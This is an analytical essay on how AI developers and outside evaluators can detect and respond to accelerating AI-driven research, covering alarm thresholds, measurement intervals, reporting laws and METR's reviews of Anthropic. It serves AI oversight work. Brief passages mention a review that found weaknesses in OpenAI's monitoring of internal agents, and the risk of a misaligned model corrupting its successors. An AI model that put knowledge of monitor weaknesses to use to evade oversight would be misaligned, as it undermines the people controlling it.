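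- It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.
- AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, which would make progress on such tasks keep accelerating.
- AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

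He thought the first two were the most plausible. Either would have raised scores once without changing the pace. Analysts have to watch the gap to tell such a step from a steeper trend. It stays at about 5 points after a one-off step but grows by another 2.5 points with every model if the pace has doubled. Even if they knew the exact size of the step, they would need about three more models to reach three standard errors, so they would have to wait another six months.

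Todd named several things to watch in the following months, including whether the next one or two big models were also above trend and whether Mythos would reach an 80 percent horizon of six hours. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart later showed about four hours for Mythos, compared with about one hour for Opus 4.6. Mythos therefore fell short of six hours but was still a big improvement.

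His caution was reasonable, even though METR later estimated that Anthropic had sped up in October 2025, roughly half a year before he wrote. According to the table above, detecting a doubling of the pace takes about 12 months with two years of past models and no known date for the change. Someone using public data and a threshold of three standard errors was therefore right to say "too early to tell", but that answer was weak evidence that nothing had changed.

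Internal models resolved much of the ambiguity about whether the pace had changed. With public models alone, one could still argue in November that there had been a single jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says the internal models that METR included make that account untenable.

OpenAI may have sped up slightly, but its latest figures differ too little from the field's trend to establish that. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, gives both rates. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, while Epoch AI's own estimate for the field is 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio is about 1.17. Under the generous assumptions of the first example,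 a change that small would take 11 models, or 22 months, to reach three standard errors. After about 15 months, it would have reached only 1.6 standard errors.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, more than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A developer using Page's test would add this single record to its running total and wait for the next model.

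### When a test becomes too easy

All these calculations assume that a better model scores noticeably higher, which stops being true once models can do almost everything on a test.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model of ability *a* answers a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−a)) of them correctly. In the table, ability rises by one unit every half year, except in the faster case, where the pace doubles to two units after the third reading.

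| Reading | Ability at a steady pace | Score | Ability if the pace doubles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

By the fifth reading, the faster developer has advanced twice as far since the third reading as the steady one, but their scores differ by less than two questions. Both lines seem to be flattening, so someone who looked only at the scores would probably conclude that progress had slowed in both cases.

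Analysts can convert scores back into ability, which is roughly what a capability index does. This removes the false slowdown but leaves a lot of noise. A model that gets two questions wrong has an estimated ability of 3.9, while one that gets a single question wrong is at 4.6. A perfect score puts no upper limit on the estimate. A test on which models score 95 percent needs about five times as many questions as one on which they score 50 percent to measure ability with the same precision, and a test on which they score 99 percent needs about 25 times as many.

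Time horizons have the same problem. METR fits a curve of this kind to each model's successes and failures, using task length in place of question difficulty, and finds the length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length is greater than any in the test, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. Todd's estimate for Mythos was about 40 hours, but the longest task was 30 hours.

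*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, which amounts to about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The measurement therefore couldn't show whether the model was behind the trend or most of a year ahead of it. Lee warns that the apparent acceleration in such readings may be an artefact of the test, so a test that is too easy can produce a false alarm as well as hide a real change.

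Some large measurement errors barely change the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the whole trend line moves up without becoming steeper.

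An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data. If METR did, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too short, and analysts would underestimate how fast horizons are growing.

The obvious remedy is a harder test. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people much longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities continued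 to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment.

In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful. This gives some information about what models can do now, but a score of zero is as bad for detecting acceleration as a perfect one. Models could get much better at designing evaluations and still score zero, as long as none of their designs were useful.

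Switching to a new test also interrupts the trend. If a developer switches tests in the month when research speeds up, it can't separate the effect of the new test from the effect of the speedup. It can avoid this by running its older models on the new test before retiring the old one. METR can do this only with models it can still access, but a developer can keep all of its own.

Records of real work can also avoid the ceiling. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are low enough that a faster pace could still show up in them. They are also much lower than benchmark results would suggest. Naam calculates that, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of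 the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. People who extrapolate from capability indexes get a horizon about 33 times as long.

Measuring agents on real work adds a source of error, because staff choose which tasks to give them. Researchers may give a better model harder problems, so its success rate can stay flat or even fall while it becomes more useful. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed. It could correct for this by saving a few hundred tasks from one month and giving them to every later model, until the models complete nearly all of them.

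## Setting the alarm level and the measurement interval

A developer can't choose how fast its research speeds up, but it can choose the multiplier at which it raises an alarm and how often it takes a reading. If the speed multiplier doubles every T months, the time it takes to climb from an alarm level a to a danger level d is:

T × log₂(d/a)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. Going from 1.5x to 3x is one doubling, so it takes six months when T is 6.

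Several delays have to fit into that time. In the worst case, the multiplier passes the alarm level just after a reading, and the developer loses a whole measurement interval, m, before the next one. Analysts then need some time, A, to turn the reading into a finding, and the protective measures have a response time, R. A warning is sure to come in time only if:

m + A + R ≤ T × log₂(d/a)

Suppose analysis takes two months and the response takes three. In the six-month example, that leaves one month, so the developer has to measure monthly. If it measured every three months, its protections could arrive two months late, when the multiplier had reached about 3.8x.

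The table keeps the danger level at 3x and the five months for analysis and response.

| Multiplier doubles every | Alarm level | Months until 3x | Longest interval that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2x | 7.0 | 2 months |
| 12 months | 1.5x | 12.0 | 7 months |
| 6 months | 2x | 3.5 | None |
| 6 months | 1.5x | 6.0 | 1 month |
| 6 months | 1.25x | 7.6 | 2.6 months |
| 3 months | 1.5x | 3.0 | None |
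| 3 months | 1.25x | 3.8 | None |
| 3 months | 1x | 4.8 | None |

If the multiplier doubles every three months, lowering the alarm level doesn't leave enough time. Even an alarm that sounded the moment research began to speed up would leave 4.8 months for work that takes five months.

Two months for analysis is also optimistic, because A has to include any lag in the indicator. Under generous assumptions, detecting even a doubled pace from a benchmark trend takes about six months, which would use up the whole six-month window.

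The developer also has to decide whether the best guess or the whole range of estimates must pass the alarm level. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, reports that METR's best guess for Anthropic was about 2x and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. An alarm set at 1.5x would go off if it used the best guess, but not if it required the whole range to be above 1.5x, even though the top of the range is the danger level in this example. The best guess seems the better choice for an early warning.

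Estimates can also jump for reasons unrelated to research speed. According to thezvi, the published estimate for Anthropic rose from "at least" 1.5x to about 1.9x in roughly six weeks. Part of the rise came from adding unreleased models to the data. The full rise would imply a doubling about every four months, so a developer should recalculate its old readings with the new data before it draws conclusions about T.

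### When no interval is short enough

One remedy is to respond faster. With T = 3 and an alarm at 1.5x, a developer that takes a reading every two weeks and spends two more weeks analysing it has about two months left to respond, which is probably too short to build serious protections. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives dates for one measure the company planned for its AI R&D threshold, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that works at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic set the goal on February 19, 2026, and completed it on October 6, seven and a half months later.

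If the response takes that long and the multiplier doubles every six months, the multiplier rises from 1x to 3x in 9.5 months, and analysis and response take all of that time. An emergency effort might be quicker. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027, and it compared its method with bug bounties that ran until September 11.

The fastest response is to pause training and take the developer's best models away from its researchers. It takes perhaps days or weeks, and the developer can then build its protections while the multiplier isn't rising. This response makes the condition much easier to meet, but the developer loses far more if the alarm is false.

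Another remedy is to build the protections before any alarm goes off. Anthropic did some of this. It had launched its planned security research projects by April 2, 2026, and finished the jailbreak work five weeks before determining that it had met its threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends strong safeguards before a developer automates AI research at all, because fully automated research could plausibly produce dramatically better AI within months, even without more chips. But a developer that builds protections early may spend heavily on ones it turns out not to need, or build the wrong ones.

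The remaining option is to track an indicator that changes before research speeds up. Each month of lead time adds a month to the window, so if T is 3 and the alarm level is 1.5x, a developer that measures monthly needs three months of lead time.

A forecast can provide that. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. But outsiders can't easily check such an alarm. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and that it kept METR from publishing some material, including its forecasts.

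### Forethought's two warning signs

The other way to anticipate a speed-up is to test what a new model can do before researchers use it. Forethought's March 2025 proposal combines such a test with a comparison of the current pace of software progress to that of 2020–23.

At Forethought's danger level of 3x, a developer that used to halve its training compute requirements every year would instead cut them to an eighth each year. That is roughly like going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra compute, but starting from models that are already very capable. The author thinks reaching 3x would probably require AI that can automate more than 75 percent of AI R&D tasks.

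The pace sign is either three years' worth of software progress within 18 months or, if AI is highly likely to be the cause, one year's worth within six months. The developer checks every two months. If it sees three years' worth in 18 months, it pauses at least temporarily while it works out whether AI is responsible and whether progress will slow down again. Trials and staff surveys can help settle the question.

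Forethought acknowledges that sudden jumps are a weakness of the pace sign, but the sign can also be late when progress accelerates gradually. The table assumes that software progress starts at 1x and speeds up smoothly, and that the developer measures it perfectly and continuously.

| Software multiplier doubles every | Reaches 3x after | 18-month test passes after | 6-month test passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
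| 24 months | 38.0 months | 32.6 months | 27.0 months |
| 12 months | 19.0 months | 20.2 months | 14.9 months |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 13.2 months | 8.8 months |
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 8.5 months | 5.7 months |

If the multiplier doubles every six months, the 18-month test passes nearly four months after the 3x danger level, when the multiplier is already 4.6x. It passes late because its long window averages the current pace with the much slower pace of a year earlier. The six-month test passes less than three weeks before 3x, so a developer that checks every two months could easily see the result too late. The pace sign therefore gives useful warning only when acceleration is slow. If the multiplier takes 24 months to double, both tests pass at least five months before 3x, but if it takes 12 months, only the six-month test passes in time.

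The autonomy sign is a test of whether AI can do many AI R&D tasks on its own. It doesn't have to measure how much a model would speed up research. It only has to be hard to believe that a model could fail the test and still make software progress three times as fast. Forethought's example has ten tasks, and a developer might argue that a model that can't do five of them won't accelerate progress significantly, even if it speeds it up by 50 percent. The proposed procedure is:

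1. Start with a very cautious test of basic research tasks, and give the model the best available tools.
2. When models come close to passing, design a harder test that still meets the same standard.
3. Pause development if a model passes the test that the developer has chosen as its trigger.
4. If the developer doubts that the model is dangerous, give it to a small number of employees and run a trial of its effect on their productivity.
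5. If the developer then decides to continue, reconsider the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would cause another pause.

After either sign, development can continue only with strong protections, including security that can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state and by the developer's own best AI, monitoring that can stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and an outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions. Forethought also wants a limit on how fast capabilities improve, with an exception for a developer that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

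### Would the autonomy test be early enough?

A developer could catch a sudden jump in the speed of AI research before it happens, if every model is tested before researchers can use it. The jump can't happen until they have the model, so the developer can still withhold it. A test run a month after staff start using the model would be too late for that.

Whether a test catches a gradual speed-up in time depends on how hard its tasks are. Anthropic's experience suggests that a cautious test would have raised an alarm early. The company's older policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had reported the same difficulty with Claude Opus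 4.5 a few months earlier. A developer following Forethought's standard would have to raise the alarm if it couldn't confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's case, that alarm would have come at least nine months before the company declared its current threshold met.

A test of whether AI can do the most important research work would have raised the alarm too late. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR estimated the pace of Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9x, and The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. In Anthropic's example, where compute and algorithms contribute equally to normal progress, a 1.9x overall pace with unchanged compute growth means software progress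 of about 2.8x. Anthropic may therefore have come close to Forethought's danger level with models that would have failed the test.

So the test has to use tasks well below that level, and a model that passes may still be far from tripling the pace of progress. A pass is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measurement. The real evidence then comes from the productivity trial in Forethought's fourth step, and a developer with a standing study could have a result in about four weeks.

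### Fixed dates or triggering events

The simplest schedule is to measure at fixed calendar intervals. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and it has changed its schedule several times.

| Policy in effect from | When Anthropic evaluates or reports |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Evaluations every three months |
| October 2024 | Evaluations after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after pretraining |
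| February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months |
| May 2026 | The same, with revised rules for extra analyses of individual models between reports |

In 2024, Anthropic, which had finished its latest round of tests three days late, said the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. The complaint is reasonable for a full set of dangerous-capability tests, which takes weeks of skilled work. It applies much less to counting agent hours or calculating the loss on a fixed text, which a computer can do every night. A developer can take these fast measurements monthly and do the thorough review twice a year.

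A more basic problem with a calendar schedule is that each interval contains more progress as research speeds up. A trigger based on effective compute adjusts for this, because measurements come sooner when progress is faster. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months.

| Speed multiplier | Time between readings with a fourfold trigger | Progress between readings on a six-month calendar, in months at the old rate |
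|---|---|---|
| 1x | 7.6 months | 6 |
| 2x | 3.8 months | 12 |
| 4x | 1.9 months | 24 |

Measuring after each fourfold increase in effective compute is still too infrequent for the example that needed monthly readings. At a 2x pace, effective compute grows about 1.4-fold in a month, so the trigger would have to be a 1.4-fold increase. The developer also needs an up-to-date estimate of algorithmic efficiency to know when it has reached the trigger. If efficiency starts growing faster and nobody notices, the developer will underestimate its effective compute and be late to take the reading that was meant to detect the speedup.

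A new internal model is much easier to recognise. METR learned of three at Anthropic whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Measuring after each run would have given a reading about every five or six weeks, close to the monthly schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly, but sets no deadline for that determination.

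Triggers tied to new models miss speed-ups that come from using an existing model more or giving it better tools. A trigger based on a jump in agent use can catch these. At OpenAI, most of the 2026 rise in researchers' spending on AI took about a month, so a trigger set at a 50 percent increase would probably have prompted a measurement while spending was still rising.

A trigger also needs an exact definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time, and suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. At Anthropic in August, Claude led 26 percent of the research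 work and was at least a close collaborator in more than 90 percent. The 50 percent threshold had been passed some time before if close collaboration counts as "substantially automated", but was still a long way off if only the work Claude led counts.

The best schedule probably combines these. A developer could take a reading before researchers get any new model, whenever agent use has grown by half since the last reading, and at least once a month in case an event goes unreported.

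### False alarms and late ones

More frequent readings and lower alarm levels both produce more false alarms. Suppose the true multiplier is 1x and each monthly reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25. An alarm set at 1.5x then has about a 2 percent chance of sounding falsely each month, and a 24 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. At 1.25x, those chances rise to 16 percent and 87 percent. If the multiplier doubles every three months, the lower level gives only about three more weeks of warning. A running total like the one Page devised would reduce the false alarms but delay some real ones.

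Whether 87 percent is too high depends on what the developer does when the alarm sounds. A response that causes a loss of c but prevents a loss of L when the danger is real is worth making if the probability of real danger is above c/L. Suppose responding late would cause a loss of 100 units. Preparations that use 1 unit are then worthwhile above a probability of 1 percent, while a pause that loses 50 units is worthwhile only above 50 percent. In the earlier example, a rise in the code count raised the chance of a doubled pace to 43 percent, which is well above the threshold for the preparations but below the threshold for the pause.

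Nobody knows the values of c and L. A late alarm could mean that a state steals a model able to speed up its own AI programme, or that a misaligned model has already influenced the training of its successors. These losses might be permanent, which is a reason to accept many false alarms. But a pause can do harm beyond lost revenue. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Its commitments to delay development at the AI R&D threshold therefore depend on its competitors. One applies if Anthropic has a significant lead, and another if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk.

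A false alarm also makes people less likely to act on the next alarm. After an unnecessary pause, managers would probably demand stronger evidence before pausing again, which would delay their response.

### Will anyone obey a low alarm?

Anthropic's policy history gives some reason to expect that a developer will loosen an inconvenient alarm. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards once an AI could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompted more tests and faster preparation, because it concluded that these capabilities didn't require the stronger safeguards. The same update removed a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones, because Anthropic's tests couldn't establish one with confidence. Version 3.0 then dropped the general commitment not to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

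On July 8, 2026, Anthropic revised its AI R&D threshold again. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant. This clarification is sensible because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. But it took effect a week before July 15, the date by which METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Even if the timing is innocent, a developer that redefines a threshold when it is close to crossing it will find it hard to convince outsiders of that.

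thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes future trust and coordination harder. He gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance. In a companion post, thezvi adds that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the policy rests on trust. GovAI is more sympathetic. On balance, it thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

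Both views are reasons not to tie a drastic response to a low alarm level. If a company has promised to stop training at 1.25x and expects a false alarm nearly every year, it will almost certainly rewrite the promise. Graded responses avoid this problem because the first steps require little. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint is an example. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy took a similar approach at the top of the scale. If the company couldn't put required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

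A graded plan might look like this, with 3x again as the danger level:

| Alarm level | Response | Months until 3x, T = 6 | Months until 3x, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | Take readings every two weeks and complete the plans for stronger protections | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.5x | Start building whatever is missing and inform outside reviewers | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 2x | Pause the largest training runs and keep new models from researchers until the protections work | 3.5 | 1.8 |

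At 2x, even the faster case is only just manageable. Two weeks between readings, two for analysis and two to carry out the pause add up to about 1.4 months, which is within the 1.8 months available. False alarms at 1.25x lead to little more than some extra measurement. By the time a pause is due, the developer has at least begun to build the protections that would let it resume.

Graded responses have their own weakness, since a company could stay at the least demanding level indefinitely by repeatedly asking for another study. Each response should therefore have a deadline after which the next one begins, unless someone with authority decides otherwise and records why. A notice period for weakening the alarm level would also help. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If a weaker alarm level could take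 effect only six months after publication, a developer couldn't avoid an imminent alarm by changing the level.

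## Getting the result to people who can act on it

The analysts who detect a speed-up usually can't stop a training run themselves. Their result has to reach executives who can, and then the board, outside reviewers, governments and the public, who might overrule those executives or put pressure on them. Some of these people may hear of it many months after the analysts do.

### Inside the company

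No leading developer appears to publish how long a reading takes to get from its analysts to its chief executive. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives an upper limit on this delay for one indicator. The August figure became public two to seven weeks after the reading, and managers presumably saw it before that.

If a developer's board of directors meets every three months and the analysts finish the day after a meeting, the directors won't hear the result for almost three months unless someone calls a special meeting. A rule that any reading above the alarm level must go to the directors within two days would prevent this delay. The analysts should send the reading themselves, because their managers may be running a project they would have to pause if the reading is high, which would give them a motive to ask for another analysis first.

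The system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model, is the quickest regular source for outsiders. Infobae reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.7x. That figure left out the unreleased models that raised METR's later figure. System cards can therefore miss the models that matter most for detecting acceleration.

### What developers have to report

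Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring a measure of research speed, because its AI R&D threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has to say how its models compare with its thresholds. The August report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by thezvi, who had doubted the value of these reports but came to think they reveal a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. However, the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it.

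California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential.

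The law doesn't cover research speed well, because it defines catastrophic risk by the harm that a single incident could do, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A doubled pace of research doesn't count by itself. A developer that never assesses its pace also has no assessment to summarise.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it gives the AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models by the time it puts the model on the market, and normally updates the report on its best models every six months. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider, but it doesn't require companies to report how fast their research is going. A company that uses a model only for its own research may never have to report on it, because the report is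 due when the model goes on the market.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits under SB 315. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January, endorsed the bill. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's founding paper, which defines four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. It isn't yet clear how closely the Illinois auditors will look at internal models or research speed.

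| Rule | Covers internal models? | Requires a measure of research speed? | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Yes | In effect, through its threshold | 6 months until the next Risk Report |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | 3 months by default, with no fixed limit if the developer sets another schedule |
| EU Code of Practice | Only partly, before release | No | 6 months for a company's best released models, with no limit for a model that stays internal |
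| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely as in California | No | Largely as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Unclear until the first audits | Unclear until the first audits | 12 months between audits, plus the time the audit takes |

Each delay in the table is the time from just after one report until the next. Anthropic's 30-day rule for unusually risky internal models can shorten the delay, but only after the company decides that a model qualifies.

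If research runs at a constant 2x its earlier pace, a developer makes what used to be two years of progress between yearly audits. Auditors can still find out whether the company's measurements were honest, but yearly audits come much too late to provide the warning.

CSET noted that early transparency laws don't focus on signs of automated AI research, so the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. In March 2025, METR asked the US government to measure how far the leading American developers were automating their R&D. A small change to the existing laws would help a lot. California could ask each developer to report its current speed multiplier and how and when it measured this, which would fit on one page.

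### What outside review adds, and how long it takes

A company that reports its own pace has reasons to overstate it, to attract investors, and to understate it, to avoid expensive protections. An outside reviewer can check the company's reasoning, and sometimes its data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that for its first review of the R&D section in Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR had five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, which few readers could have established from the public text.

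METR's reviews of the R&D sections in the February and August reports each came out at least nine weeks after the report, according to the dates in METR's *Updates*. Someone who waits for a scheduled report and then for METR's review of it could hear about a speed-up more than eight months after it began, even if Anthropic's analysts noticed it within days.

METR's investigation of Anthropic went much deeper. According to thezvi, METR got most of what it asked for, including historical data on algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents over time, and records linking progress to individual staff. It also held about 15 interviews. Mother Jones reports that four researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation.

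The 11 weeks do not include preparation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the two organisations started the process earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. The review also took up Anthropic staff's time. METR worked most closely with two people it considers the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration, and they spent much of their time collecting data and answering questions. In a rapid takeoff, a review like this would occupy the people who should be making the next measurement.

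Access is harder to get than money for such reviews, because it depends on each company's consent. Money probably doesn't limit them. Two reviews a year at each of five developers would take about 440 person-weeks, or roughly ten full-time researchers, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Narrower reviews can be much faster. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the day Anthropic released the model, so the review added no delay for the public. In three weeks, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. These reviewers had a finished model or a working system to test, whereas reviewers studying acceleration have to reconstruct several years of a company's research. A reviewer who has done that once should need much less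 time to update the reconstruction.

### METR's October proposal

METR set out how it wants to do such work in a proposal published on October 14, 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the subject into three questions:

- Do a developer's models pursue goals that nobody intended, and could training be hiding the evidence?
- Could its internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
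- How much is AI automation speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company?

METR also wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews matter because an employee may not want to contradict her company's official estimate in front of a manager.

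Speed matters because an assessment goes out of date while the reviewers are writing it. If the multiplier doubles every three months, it will be about 1.8 times as high at the end of an 11-week study as at the start. A reviewer could publish a provisional estimate after two weeks and correct it later. It would have a wider range of error, but it might be the only estimate available while people can still act on it.

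The demand for openness about redactions goes beyond the terms of METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also have withdrawn partway through for any reason. But companies couldn't delay publication by withholding approval, because METR made clear that the draft it sent them one week before the planned date was only a notice.

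### Putting evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry on September 12, 2026, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5 (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. By October 8, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had changed.

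On October 15, 33 days after Amodei's proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

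Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators on the second tier see less than METR does but can still publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those on the first tier, the lowest, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report.

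The main benefit for detecting acceleration is that if the METR staff see an indicator when Anthropic's risk team does, they can skip most of the data collection and start checking the reading right away. The terms CNA describes don't let them stop a training run, though. They can try to persuade Anthropic's managers, or they can publish, which helps only if someone outside the company is ready to respond.

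One proposal for protecting trade secrets would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. No evaluator could then compare internal data from both, which would make it harder to learn whether a speed-up is happening across the industry or only at one developer. Another proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work, which could make it difficult to hold the private interviews that METR proposes.

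Reviewers who work so closely with a company may also become less independent. Companies choose their own evaluators, and METR depends on the companies' cooperation. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's report on the company during the project, and the co-author turned it down. METR says its updated rules would now require recusal in such a case. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

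### The argument over redaction

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The redaction added little delay, since the public version came out within a week of the end of METR's work, but it made the result harder for people outside the two organizations to judge.

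McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The second argument is somewhat persuasive. If a new way of using agents had doubled one company's pace, a full explanation could help several competitors, including some with weaker protections, do the same within months.

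He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's have doubts about how to interpret the data. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic of rapid takeoff wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Like the sceptic, a government deciding whether to intervene can accept or reject METR's estimate but can't check it for mistakes.

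Developers have a much stronger case for redacting the causes of a speed-up than its size. A rival learns very little from a company's speed multiplier or its confidence interval, except that the speed-up is possible. But the causes are also the best evidence about whether the speed-up will continue, so a report that omits them is least convincing about the future. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI soon afterwards published richer data about its own research than METR's report contained, so a developer can disclose more than Anthropic did. However, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress, so it had less to hide.

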